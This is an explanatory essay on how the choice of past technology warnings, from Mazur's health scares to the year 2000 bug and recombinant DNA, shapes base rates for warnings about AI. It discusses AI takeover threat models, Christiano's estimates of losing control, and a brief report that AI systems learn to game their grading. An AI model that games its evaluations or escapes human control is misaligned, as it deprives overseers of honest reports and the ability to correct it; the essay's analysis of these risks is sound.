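# Choosing which past technology warnings to compare with warnings about AI

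## Why the choice of past warnings decides the answer

Some researchers, company heads and politicians warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and some of them say human extinction is possible. Waiting to see whether they are right is a poor plan, so people on both sides of the argument ask how often earlier warnings about technology came true. The answer depends on which earlier warnings they count.

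Two published lists show how much the choice matters. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology and judged 18 of the warnings valid. In the unpublished manuscript *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green and Armstrong (2011) examined 26 past alarms about human-caused environmental disasters and judged none of them accurate. Someone starting from Mazur's list would expect a warning to be right 58% of the time, while someone starting from Green and Armstrong's would expect it to be wrong.

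Part of the gap arises because the studies judged warnings differently. Mazur asked whether a real threat to health existed, while Green and Armstrong asked whether an alarming forecast was accurate, so a warning that exaggerated a real hazard could pass the first test and fail the second. The studies also chose their cases differently. Mazur used a set from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, while Green and Armstrong sought analogies to the alarm over global warming, gathered 71 proposals and kept those that met their criteria. Their count of zero accurate forecasts calls for caution in any case, because the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". Even if every warning were judged correctly, two lists could disagree just as widely if they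 contained different kinds of warning.

### The basic terms

A *warning* is a public claim that a named technology will or may cause a named harm. An *alarm dataset* is a list of past warnings with a verdict on each. The journalist J.W. Anderson, reviewing Mazur's book for the magazine Resources, mentions two alarms that such a list could include, a true one about the drug thalidomide and a false one about cranberries treated with a supposedly carcinogenic herbicide.

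The *base rate* is the share of warnings that came true, among those in a chosen set that have a verdict. The *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. A *feature* is a property of a warning that people could have known when they heard it, such as the warner's profession. "The harm turned out to be mild" is not a feature, because it depends on the verdict. A *filter* is a rule that keeps only the warnings with certain features, and those warnings form a *subset*.

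In an invented dataset of twelve warnings, two are unresolved, four came true and six proved false, so the base rate among the resolved warnings is 40%. Counting only the resolved warnings from scientific institutions leaves five, three of them true, and raises the rate to 60%. Counting only the resolved warnings of irreversible harm instead leaves four, one of them true, and lowers the rate to 25%. Applying both filters leaves only one warning, which was false, so the rate is 0%.

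### The outside view

Taking the *outside view* means starting a forecast from the record of similar cases. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the idea to an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The book took another eight years, and no school ever used it.

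Fox knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast, which had been as optimistic as everyone else's. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes this *inside view* as a general habit, in which decision makers treat their problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. The remedy is to start with the base rate and then adjust it. For example, if you had to guess a woman's height knowing only that she lives in New York City, you would start with the average height of women in the city. You would then guess a little higher if you learned that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

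Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not offer the story as evidence, but forecasting tournaments provide some. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a text classifier to detect reference classes in forecasters' written reasons. Forecasters who used reference classes more were more accurate, with a correlation of .18 among 485 people in a 2019 tournament and .32 across 1,948 yearly records from an earlier one. These correlations are modest, and they don't show whether using reference classes improved accuracy or whether good forecasters simply reason more thoroughly in writing. The length of the written reasons also predicted accuracy, but less well. The 2019 questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile that summer, stayed open for only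 97 days on average, so success on them is weak evidence about warnings that may take decades to resolve.

### The reference class problem

Kahneman writes that the method gives a rough idea of the right figure "if the reference class is properly chosen". Philosophers have long known that this condition is difficult to meet. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that one can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

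Choosing which past cases to compare is relatively easy in car insurance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain that an insurer might begin with all drivers in a customer's city, then narrow the group by the customer's age and type of car. Each step leaves fewer drivers, but they resemble the customer more. Insurers can narrow the group this way because accidents are common. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change the estimate by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate.

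Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock considered the possibility, as of 2015, that Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. One could count this as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. All three descriptions are correct, and nothing about the event itself determines which one to use.

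Past warnings about technology are scarce as well as varied. Sorting them by five yes-or-no features gives 32 possible combinations, but Mazur's whole list has 31 warnings, so a search for an exact match on all five would often find nothing. Even a milder filter can make the estimate much less precise. If we treat the warnings as independent draws, a rate of 58% from 31 cases has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the same rate from four cases would have a standard error of about 25. Limiting the class to warnings that resemble those about AI therefore makes the rate less reliable, while a wider class gives a steadier rate but includes warnings that may have little to do with AI.

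Hájek argues that dropping the history and stating a personal probability does not avoid the reference class problem. Philosophers usually treat it as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, but he argues that versions of the rival views, including the view that probabilities are degrees of personal belief, face variants of it too. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can shrink the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case, and the warning about AI is an individual case.

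### Whether AI risk has a reference class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the exercise fails for AI because human extinction through AI is "an event like no other". People have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons bears on the most important questions, whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroids, for which researchers can use a physical model and thousands of observed small impacts to extrapolate to large ones. Since governments owe the public a justification for costly rules, Narayanan and Kapoor want them to put no weight on estimates of the probability of extinction through AI.

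Business forecasters tend to take the opposite view. Koller and Lovallo, writing for McKinsey, argue that one can find a reference class even for ground-breaking innovations, and that it might contain five cases or 500. That is true, but it is a weak reply, because anyone can find a class for anything and the dispute is over whether its rate helps predict the new case.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede more than their conclusion suggests. They call the absence of a reference class for AI "a matter of degree, not kind", and they allow that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative insight. If similarity comes in degrees, a distant reference class should get little weight rather than none. Their argument does establish that no base rate can be treated as *the* probability of extinction from AI, least of all to justify government restrictions on people who reject the comparison.

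Although extinction through AI has no precedent, there are many past public warnings about new technologies. Their base rate measures how often people who raised this kind of alarm turned out to be right. It doesn't measure whether superintelligence is possible or controllable. The base rate at least gives people a starting point if they have no good independent evidence on those questions, but anyone who does have such evidence should move a long way from it.

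Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI is dangerous, raises a different objection in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He criticizes people who name a reference class and then declare further argument suspect. He accepts predicting from past cases when the task is homework. Students in one experiment expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, just as they had on earlier tasks. Each new essay is another draw "from the same barrel". He argues that there are no past cases of the same kind from which to predict what self-improving AI will do.

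Yudkowsky's evidence is that when people apply the method to AI, their answer depends on which class they choose. One pseudonymous commenter grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which allegedly have a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the jumps in growth rate that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky offered a third class, the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and concluded from it that expecting continuity makes one look foolish. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis". In the comments, he added the more damaging charge that people search for a class that supports what they already believe.

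Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the conversation. He described inside and outside views as a continuum and proposed that both sides say what their abstractions leave out and how well those abstractions have worked before. This seems the better rule, and it is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky wrote. The objection counts against stopping at a base rate but not against starting from one, although the charge of selective search also applies to choosing the starting base rate.

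In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) guesses that only about a fifth of the people he hears using the phrase "outside view" have a reference class in mind. Others mean deference to experts, or a feeling that the claim sounds weird. He reserves "analogy" for comparisons with fewer cases and looser similarity. By that standard, a filtered subset of four or five old warnings is nearer to an analogy, so the success of reference classes in the tournaments is not a reason to trust it.

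The most practical answer to the tennis objection comes from Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which sets many reference classes for superhuman AI side by side. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, the starting estimate for human extinction through AI by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are classes of events and not of warnings, but the exercise has the same form. Some of the averages:

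| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | Share of other species that died out as a result | 6.69% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that a current system kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
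| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The top row is more than a thousand times the bottom one. Defending a high figure requires holding that AI resembles a new species more than it resembles an asteroid or a faulty car, which is a debatable claim. The estimate for inventions also depends, less obviously, on how many inventions are counted. Freitas-Groff used the *Jeffreys prior*, a standard starting assumption, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which turns k true cases out of n into the estimate (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so k is zero and only n affects the result. Counting seven threatening inventions gives an estimate of 6.25%, while counting 81 gives 0.6%.

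This spread doesn't show which class is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 can't guide a government. But it ties each figure to an assumption, so two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand can find out whether they disagree about the history or about what AI is like.

### From dispute to procedure

Anyone who wants a base rate for the warning about AI therefore has five tasks, and their order matters because of Yudkowsky's charge of selective search.

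1. Describe the warning: which technology, what harm, by what date. "AI is dangerous" matches nearly everything.
2. Choose the features to match on, with a reason for each, before looking at which past warnings came true. The main candidates are who gives the warning, whether the harm is new, whether it is irreversible, whether the technology acts by itself or people misuse it, and how far ahead the harm lies.
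3. Filter the alarm dataset by those features, applying each rule to every warning, including the awkward ones.
4. Compute the base rate and state it together with the number of cases behind it.
5. Check the figure by changing one choice at a time. If dropping a single feature moves the rate from 20% to 60%, the person reporting it should give both numbers and name the feature.

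## Writing down the AI warning and its time horizon

People who warn of "AI risk" may mean human extinction, machines seizing power, criminals shutting down a power grid or terrorists releasing an engineered virus. These harms would come about in different ways and at different speeds. A past warning that resembles one AI warning may have little in common with the others, so each needs its own match.

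A form with six entries keeps them apart:

1. Who gives the warning?
2. What harm do they expect?
3. How would it come about?
4. How severe would it be, and could people reverse it?
5. By when?
6. With what probability, and on what condition?

The first five answers supply the features for matching. The first is included because experts and outsiders may differ in how often they are right. We need the probability to judge the warners fairly. If ten people each warn of a different disaster with a 10% chance, they should expect about one disaster. Someone who then counts one true warning and nine false ones might conclude that these people exaggerate, even though the result matches their probabilities.

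If the warner didn't give the information for an entry, the entry should read "not stated". Filling it in with a plausible date or mechanism would record a different warning from the one given.

### Three warnings about AI

In May 2023 a large group of researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It contains no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen.

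The organisers' other remarks don't settle how AI would cause the harm. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, distinguished "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" from the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023), which sounds like a warning about what AI itself will do. But he also told reporters of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, and the list reproduced in Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) includes people using AI to make bioweapons. The signatories could therefore agree on the sentence while fearing different things.

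Paul Christiano was much more specific. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die", and said that even if they didn't, human self-determination would end. He found "high" hard to quantify, but put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

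Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton are concerned that training rewards AI systems for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. In an interview a week after the lecture, Christiano said he thinks a rapid "intelligence explosion" would then probably produce systems that developers could no longer control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is an *agency warning*, meaning a warning that the technology will itself act, spread or adapt against human wishes.

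A *misuse warning* is a warning that people will use the technology to do harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, issued several in May 2025. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, NCSC analysts saw a "realistic possibility" that by 2027 highly capable attackers would find critical systems easier to break into. Skilled attackers would use AI to find flaws that nobody had yet fixed. The analysts were "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". On the scale that British intelligence analysts share, a realistic possibility is a chance of 40% to just under 50%.

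The same analysts thought it almost certain (95% or more) that AI would make intrusions more effective, and unlikely (25% to 35%) that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027. Each of these claims needs its own form. The table includes only the claim about critical systems.

| | Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI takeover, November 2026 | Critical systems, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
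| Who warns | AI scientists, company heads, public figures | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Analysts at Britain's cyber agency |
| What harm | Human extinction | AI systems "call the shots" on Earth | Critical systems more exposed to skilled attackers |
| How it comes about | Not stated | Developers lose control of superintelligent AI | Attackers use AI to find unfixed flaws |
| Severity and reversibility | Total and irreversible | Many deaths "reasonably likely"; end of human self-determination | Not stated; defenders can fix flaws |
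| By when | Not stated | November 2029, with some of the risk in the first 6 to 12 months | 2027 |
| Probability and condition | Not stated | "High"; about 50% at full speed | 40% to 50%, if defences lag |

The three warnings should be compared with different past cases. A filter for irreversible harm keeps the extinction statement and Christiano's warning but drops the cyber warning. A filter for deadlines within ten years keeps Christiano's warning and the cyber warning but can't classify the extinction statement, which gives no date. Even "by 2027" is ambiguous, since it could mean the start or the end of that year.

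### The deadline and the delay

"By when" can refer to two lengths of time. The first is the time from the warning to the *stated deadline*, the date by which the warner expects the harm. The second is the *delay* between when people start using a technology and when the harm appears. With thalidomide the delay was a matter of months, because the drug damaged children in the womb. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so someone who checked on a group of workers after ten years could have called the asbestos warning a false alarm.

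Most of Christiano's three years would pass before the technology exists. Once it does, he expects the harm could follow quickly. A three-year warning about a product already in wide use has the same deadline but is a poor match, because people can examine that product's record for early signs of trouble, whereas they can only study a future AI system's weaker predecessors. The form should record the deadline, the delay, and whether the technology was in use when the warning came.

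The year 2000 computer bug shows how much the two can differ. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so from 1 January 2000 many programs would mistake the new year for 1900. Some of this software had been running for decades. The consultant Peter de Jager published a prominent warning, "Doomsday 2000", in 1993, a little over six years before the deadline. Other people went on to predict anything from faulty bills to failed power grids and accidental missile launches. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado over the new year to guard against false missile alerts. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

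People still disagree about whether the warning was right. The programmers who did the repairs say they worked. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy, which started late, spent much less and came through about as well. Defenders of the effort answer that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from corrections that international suppliers had already made. Some errors slipped through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome, which staff took months to notice. So the bug was real and could hurt people, but that doesn't show that power grids would have failed without the repairs. For that larger claim, the year 2000 bug is an *averted case*, a warning followed by preventive action, where the absence of harm doesn't show whether the warning was right.

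The fixed date helped because everybody knew when the work had to be finished. None of the AI warnings has a date like that. November 2029 is the end of the period Christiano chose to discuss, and nothing in particular is due to happen then.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) also had a firm deadline, but its forecast is much easier to judge. Ehrlich, a biologist, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. This was a warning about technology only in a loose sense. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay on failed predictions of doom, the theory was that modern agriculture, sanitation and medicine had let the population outgrow what the Earth could support. Famines in the 1970s, in countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed millions of people, far fewer than Ehrlich forecast.

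Ehrlich wrote that the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes people started, so his forecast can't be defended by pointing out that new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests in those years. A similar defence does work for the programmers who warned about the year 2000 bug, because they mostly said that disaster would follow *unless* someone repaired the software. The sixth entry includes the condition because an averted disaster and a failed forecast would otherwise look the same in the record.

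In a revised edition, Ehrlich widened the period to the 1970s and 1980s. People who issue warnings often move their deadlines, sometimes for good reason. In January 2024 the NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging within two years. Its May 2025 assessment ran to 2027. In November 2026, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency called it highly likely that, by 2028, critical national infrastructure would suffer a ransomware attack involving malware that uses AI. The three forecasts differ in content but overlap, so treating them as three independent tests of the agency's judgement would overstate the evidence.

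The first forecast's two-year period ended in January 2026, but it is still hard to judge whether the forecast was right. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws. That doesn't refute the forecast, because the agency's analysts had expected AI to improve existing methods more than to create new ones. Judging it would require an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without AI. To check a warning, people need to be able to observe the harm and trace its cause, as well as know the deadline.

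### How the horizon changes a rate

A warning can come true early, but it can only prove false once its deadline has passed. This asymmetry distorts any base rate that mixes short and long horizons. Take an invented dataset of twenty warnings:

| Time from warning to deadline | True | False | Unresolved | Base rate among resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or less | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% |
| More than ten years | 3 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
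| All | 5 | 9 | 6 | 36% |

Six of the long-range warnings are still open, and the 75% rate for that group leaves them out. That rate is nearly four times the rate for short-range warnings, but it will fall to 30% if nothing happens before the six deadlines. Counting the open warnings as false now would be no better than leaving them out, because some may still come true.

A fairer rule is to keep only those warnings whose whole period has passed, including the ones that came true early. This rule removes most recent warnings with long horizons, which may include the ones most like those about AI. The problem is smaller for older lists. Mazur published verdicts on controversies from 1948 to 1971 more than thirty years after the last of them, by which time many slow harms would have appeared.

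### Converting one horizon into another

Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within 50 years and wants to compare this with past warnings that had ten-year deadlines. The usual conversion assumes a *constant hazard*, which means that the risk is the same in every year that the catastrophe has not yet happened. If the chance over T years is p, the chance over t years is

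1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

If the annual risk is constant, p = 0.10 and T = 50 give an annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/50), or about 0.21%, and a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.9^(10/50), or about 2.1%. A set of ten-year warnings that came true 10% of the time would therefore not support a warning of 10% over 50 years, because that rate implies a fifty-year risk of about 41%.

The conversion is also useful for forecasts that cover a single year. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. An OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025, although most participants had not expected it until after 2030.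 If the annual risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would come to 3% over a decade, and 1.5% a year to 14%.

But the experts answered only for 2028, and the risk in later years could differ. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak. Those who answered a second time lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% after a trial in which the AI models of mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. They still expected AI-assisted novices to do better in 2030 than in 2026. If that improvement raises the danger, applying the 2028 rate to the following decade will understate the risk.

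The conversion fails more seriously when most of the risk comes from a single event. Suppose the only danger is the arrival of superintelligent AI, which happens once and has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it arrives in year 5, the ten-year risk is 10%, but if it arrives in year 30, the ten-year risk is zero. The fifty-year risk is 10% in both cases, so assuming a constant hazard gives a ten-year risk of 2.1%, which is wrong for either arrival date.

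How the risk is spread over time also affects what we can learn from ten years without a catastrophe. If the hazard is constant, the chance of a catastrophe over the remaining forty years falls to about 8.1%. If the danger is due to arrive in year 30, the chance is still 10%. People who point out that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe are implicitly assuming something closer to a constant hazard. Christiano and others who expect the danger to arrive with superintelligence have no reason to be reassured by the quiet years, but they can't cite those years as evidence for their view either.

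In Patel's interview, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of takeover over the same year at significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. If takeover can happen only after superintelligence arrives, these figures imply that he thinks superintelligence would lead to takeover within that year well over 30% of the time. A critic could dispute the arrival date or the chance of losing control afterwards, and past warnings might be relevant to only one of these.

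The conversion can also make consistent estimates appear to conflict if their conditions are ignored. Under a constant hazard, Christiano's coin flip over three years becomes about 21% a year, but in the interview he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The coin flip assumes that development goes ahead as fast as possible, while the 10% allows for the chance that it slows down. He also said in Toronto that much of the three-year risk comes later in the period.

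### Warnings that say "may" and give no date

In September 2026, two months before the lecture, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Anyone comparing that warning with a past one would have to decide whether "very near" meant one year or five. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had been only slightly more definite about AI's effect on cyberattacks and defence: "the timeline is not years, it is months". Nobody had specified how many months would have to pass before that warning counted as wrong. By November software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise'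 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

A warning can name an event instead of a date. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation when the next war came. War came in 1939 and bombing destroyed whole cities, but European civilisation survived, so we can judge his warning wrong. Also in 1932, the mining writer T. A. Rickard warned that the misuse of metals menaced civilisation. Palladium quotes both men and notes that Rickard named no particular weapon. He also gave no date, and no war or period of peace since then could have proved him wrong.

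The word "may" adds a second difficulty. Someone who says a technology may cause a disaster has claimed only that the probability is above zero. People will remember the warning as correct if the disaster happens, and the warner can fairly reply that it was only a possibility if it doesn't. Adding a deadline doesn't fully solve this, because a disaster that "may" happen by 2030 and then doesn't could have had a 2% or a 60% chance.

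Leaving undated warnings out of the dataset would discard the ones most similar to the 2023 extinction statement, which also gives no date. Keeping them in a separate group would be misleading, because an undated warning can be resolved only by coming true, so the base rate among resolved cases will be 100%. The best available compromise is to give all undated warnings the same period, say 30 years, before looking at what happened, and then repeat the count with 10 and 50 years. These periods are arbitrary, but if the rate barely changes between them, the missing dates matter less than they seemed to. If the rate changes a lot, quoting a single number for the extinction statement is not justified.

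## Matching on who gives the warning

People who take AI risk seriously often mention that prize-winning scientists are worried. Sceptics reply that experts have been wrong before. Neither point helps much with matching, because "expert" can mean someone who builds the technology, someone who studies the harm, or just someone eminent. It is better to ask four narrower questions, which documents from the time can usually answer:

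1. Does the warner work on the technology?
2. Does the warner have training in the science of the harm?
3. Does the warner gain or lose by giving the warning?
4. Do colleagues back the warning, oppose it or disagree among themselves?

The first two questions can have different answers for the same person. From 1917 to 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium paint, shaping their brushes with their tongues. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) describes how Harrison Martland began publishing studies of their illnesses in 1925. Eighteen of the women had died by 1931. Martland did not make the paint, but he understood the disease. Working with a technology gives people knowledge of it, but also reasons not to look for harm. Doctors who used X-rays every day knew their machines well, yet for decades they gave patients dangerous doses for complaints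 as minor as acne. Even Martland warned only about quacks who sold radioactive water and did not challenge his colleagues' methods.

### What Mazur's study found

The best evidence on whether the source of a warning matters comes from Mazur's study of health warnings. Mazur used cases compiled by Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes of public alarm and studied 45 of them in detail. Mazur dropped the cases that posed no serious threat to health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine, which left 31 warnings, 18 of them valid.

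For each warning, Mazur identified who had informed the first journalist to report the danger. He counted the source as reputable science if professional scientists at a recognised research institution had done the work and reported it in a recognised publication, usually after peer review. The early warnings about X-ray machines for fitting shoes rested on accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer, while those about adding fluoride to drinking water came from politically active laypeople in Wisconsin, who objected to it as "rat poison".

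Warnings from scientists doing normal research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Mazur considered this the clearest hallmark of a true warning. According to Resources, he also found that warnings were less likely to be true if other health scares were already in the news. Warnings that people tried to hype were no more or less likely to be true.

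If each of the 31 warnings came from one of these two kinds of source, the scientists must have been right more than 58% of the time and the others less than 50%. In an invented split that fits, 13 of 16 warnings from scientists were true (81%), compared with 5 of 15 from everyone else (33%). The gap of 48 percentage points would then have a standard error of about 16 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

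A few changed verdicts could still shrink the gap considerably, and Mazur made all the final judgements himself, drawing on experts' assessments. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, re-examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, seven of which they credited to Mazur. They accepted none of the seven, but a case could fail their test even if Mazur had judged it correctly. They required that regulators had acted and that later science had shown with high confidence that the risk was absent. The warning about chemical mace failed only because nobody had regulated mace. They concluded that the risk was real in only two of the seven cases, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG.

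Counting those two warnings as true would raise Mazur's base rate from 58% to 65%. If both had come from officials or citizens, that group's rate in the invented split would rise from 33% to 47%, and scientists would be right 1.7 times as often as that group instead of 2.4 times. The verdict on MSG is open to dispute, since American food regulators classify it as generally safe.

The method is also partly circular. Mazur generally accepted the verdicts of orthodox bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, even when some scientists dissented. Where the evidence was inconclusive, he followed the regulators. He counted warnings about unnecessary X-rays as valid because regulators agree that people should avoid them, although nobody had established whether very low doses do harm. A lasting mistake by the scientific establishment can affect both the warning and the later verdict, which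 makes establishment warnings look more reliable than they are. This circularity probably explains only part of the result, because scientists had three decades of further research to correct their mistakes.

Classifying each warning by its first source also oversimplifies some controversies. Mazur classed Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides, as a citizen, although she had scientific training. Some respectable scientists and doctors shared the worries about fluoride. Mazur wrote in 1996 that health professionals had been reckless to promote mass fluoridation as early as 1951, given how little data they had, so warnings about it may have been reasonable at the time even if they turned out to be false.

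All 31 cases are American and concern health. Lawless wanted a representative sample but applied no strict criteria for inclusion, and he left out workplace hazards. None of the cases resembles a machine that escapes human control.

Anyone who accepts Mazur's result still has to decide which of his groups the AI warnings belong to. Many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were scientists at recognised institutions, so a lenient coder would call it reputable science. A strict coder would leave it out of the scientific group, because a one-sentence statement is not a report of research and the case for extinction risk rests more on argument than on measured harm. Mazur's figures give a starting estimate below 50% under the strict reading and above 58% under the lenient one.

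### An insider warning and an outsider warning

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that the instructor, Robert Pollack, feared the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and contacted Berg to insist that the experiment stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the project.

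Other researchers came to share the concern. As *Trust in Science* explains, they worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins or cancer viruses, because nobody could predict how the new combinations would behave. In 1973, participants at a scientific conference decided to make their concerns public. This led to a 1974 letter in *Science* and *Nature*, described in *A Controversy On Tape*, in which Berg and other leading molecular biologists announced a voluntary pause. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the strictness of containment should match each experiment's estimated risk.

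These people knew the technology as well as anyone, but their knowledge of the harm was more uneven. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that biochemists did much of the early work and had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

The feared microbes never appeared, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, conclude that the fears were "greatly overstated". The claim that such experiments were highly dangerous is better judged false than treated as a case of averted disaster. Researchers did take precautions, but the American authorities later relaxed many of the rules, and the work grew into a large industry without producing the disaster. The more modest claim that nobody knew the risk was true in 1974.

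The warning about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, came from people outside the field. In 2008 Walter Wagner, who had a minor in physics and had worked in nuclear medicine, sued in Hawaii to stop the collider, arguing that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, had an obvious interest in reassuring people, but others could check this argument without trusting them. The court dismissed the case, and the collider has run for years without harming the planet.

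| Warning | Works on the technology | Trained in the science of the harm | Gains or loses by warning | Colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium dial paint, 1925 | No | Yes | Little either way | Accepted it for dial painting, not more widely | True |
| Fluoridation, around 1950 | No | No | No obvious financial stake | Mostly opposed | False |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Partly | Lost research time | Mostly backed | False |
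| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | No | No | No obvious financial stake | Opposed | False |
| AI takeover, 2026 | Yes | No settled science exists | Mixed | Divided | Open |

These cases were chosen to illustrate the features, so nothing can be inferred from the share of warnings that proved true. The table is still useful for judging comparisons. The collider warning differs from the AI warning in who raised it and how the field responded, so it is a poor precedent. The recombinant DNA warning is a much closer match, but it does not support the view that insiders must be right about the dangers of their own work.

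### How AI experts divide

Many of the people who warn about AI, including Hinton, Bengio and Christiano, helped create it, but their knowledge of the harm is harder to assess. Britain's cyber analysts are trained to judge attacks on computer systems, and biologists can judge whether AI would help someone make a virus. Nobody has a comparable record of studying machines that take over. The closest specialists are researchers who work on keeping AI under human control, but many of them chose that work because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

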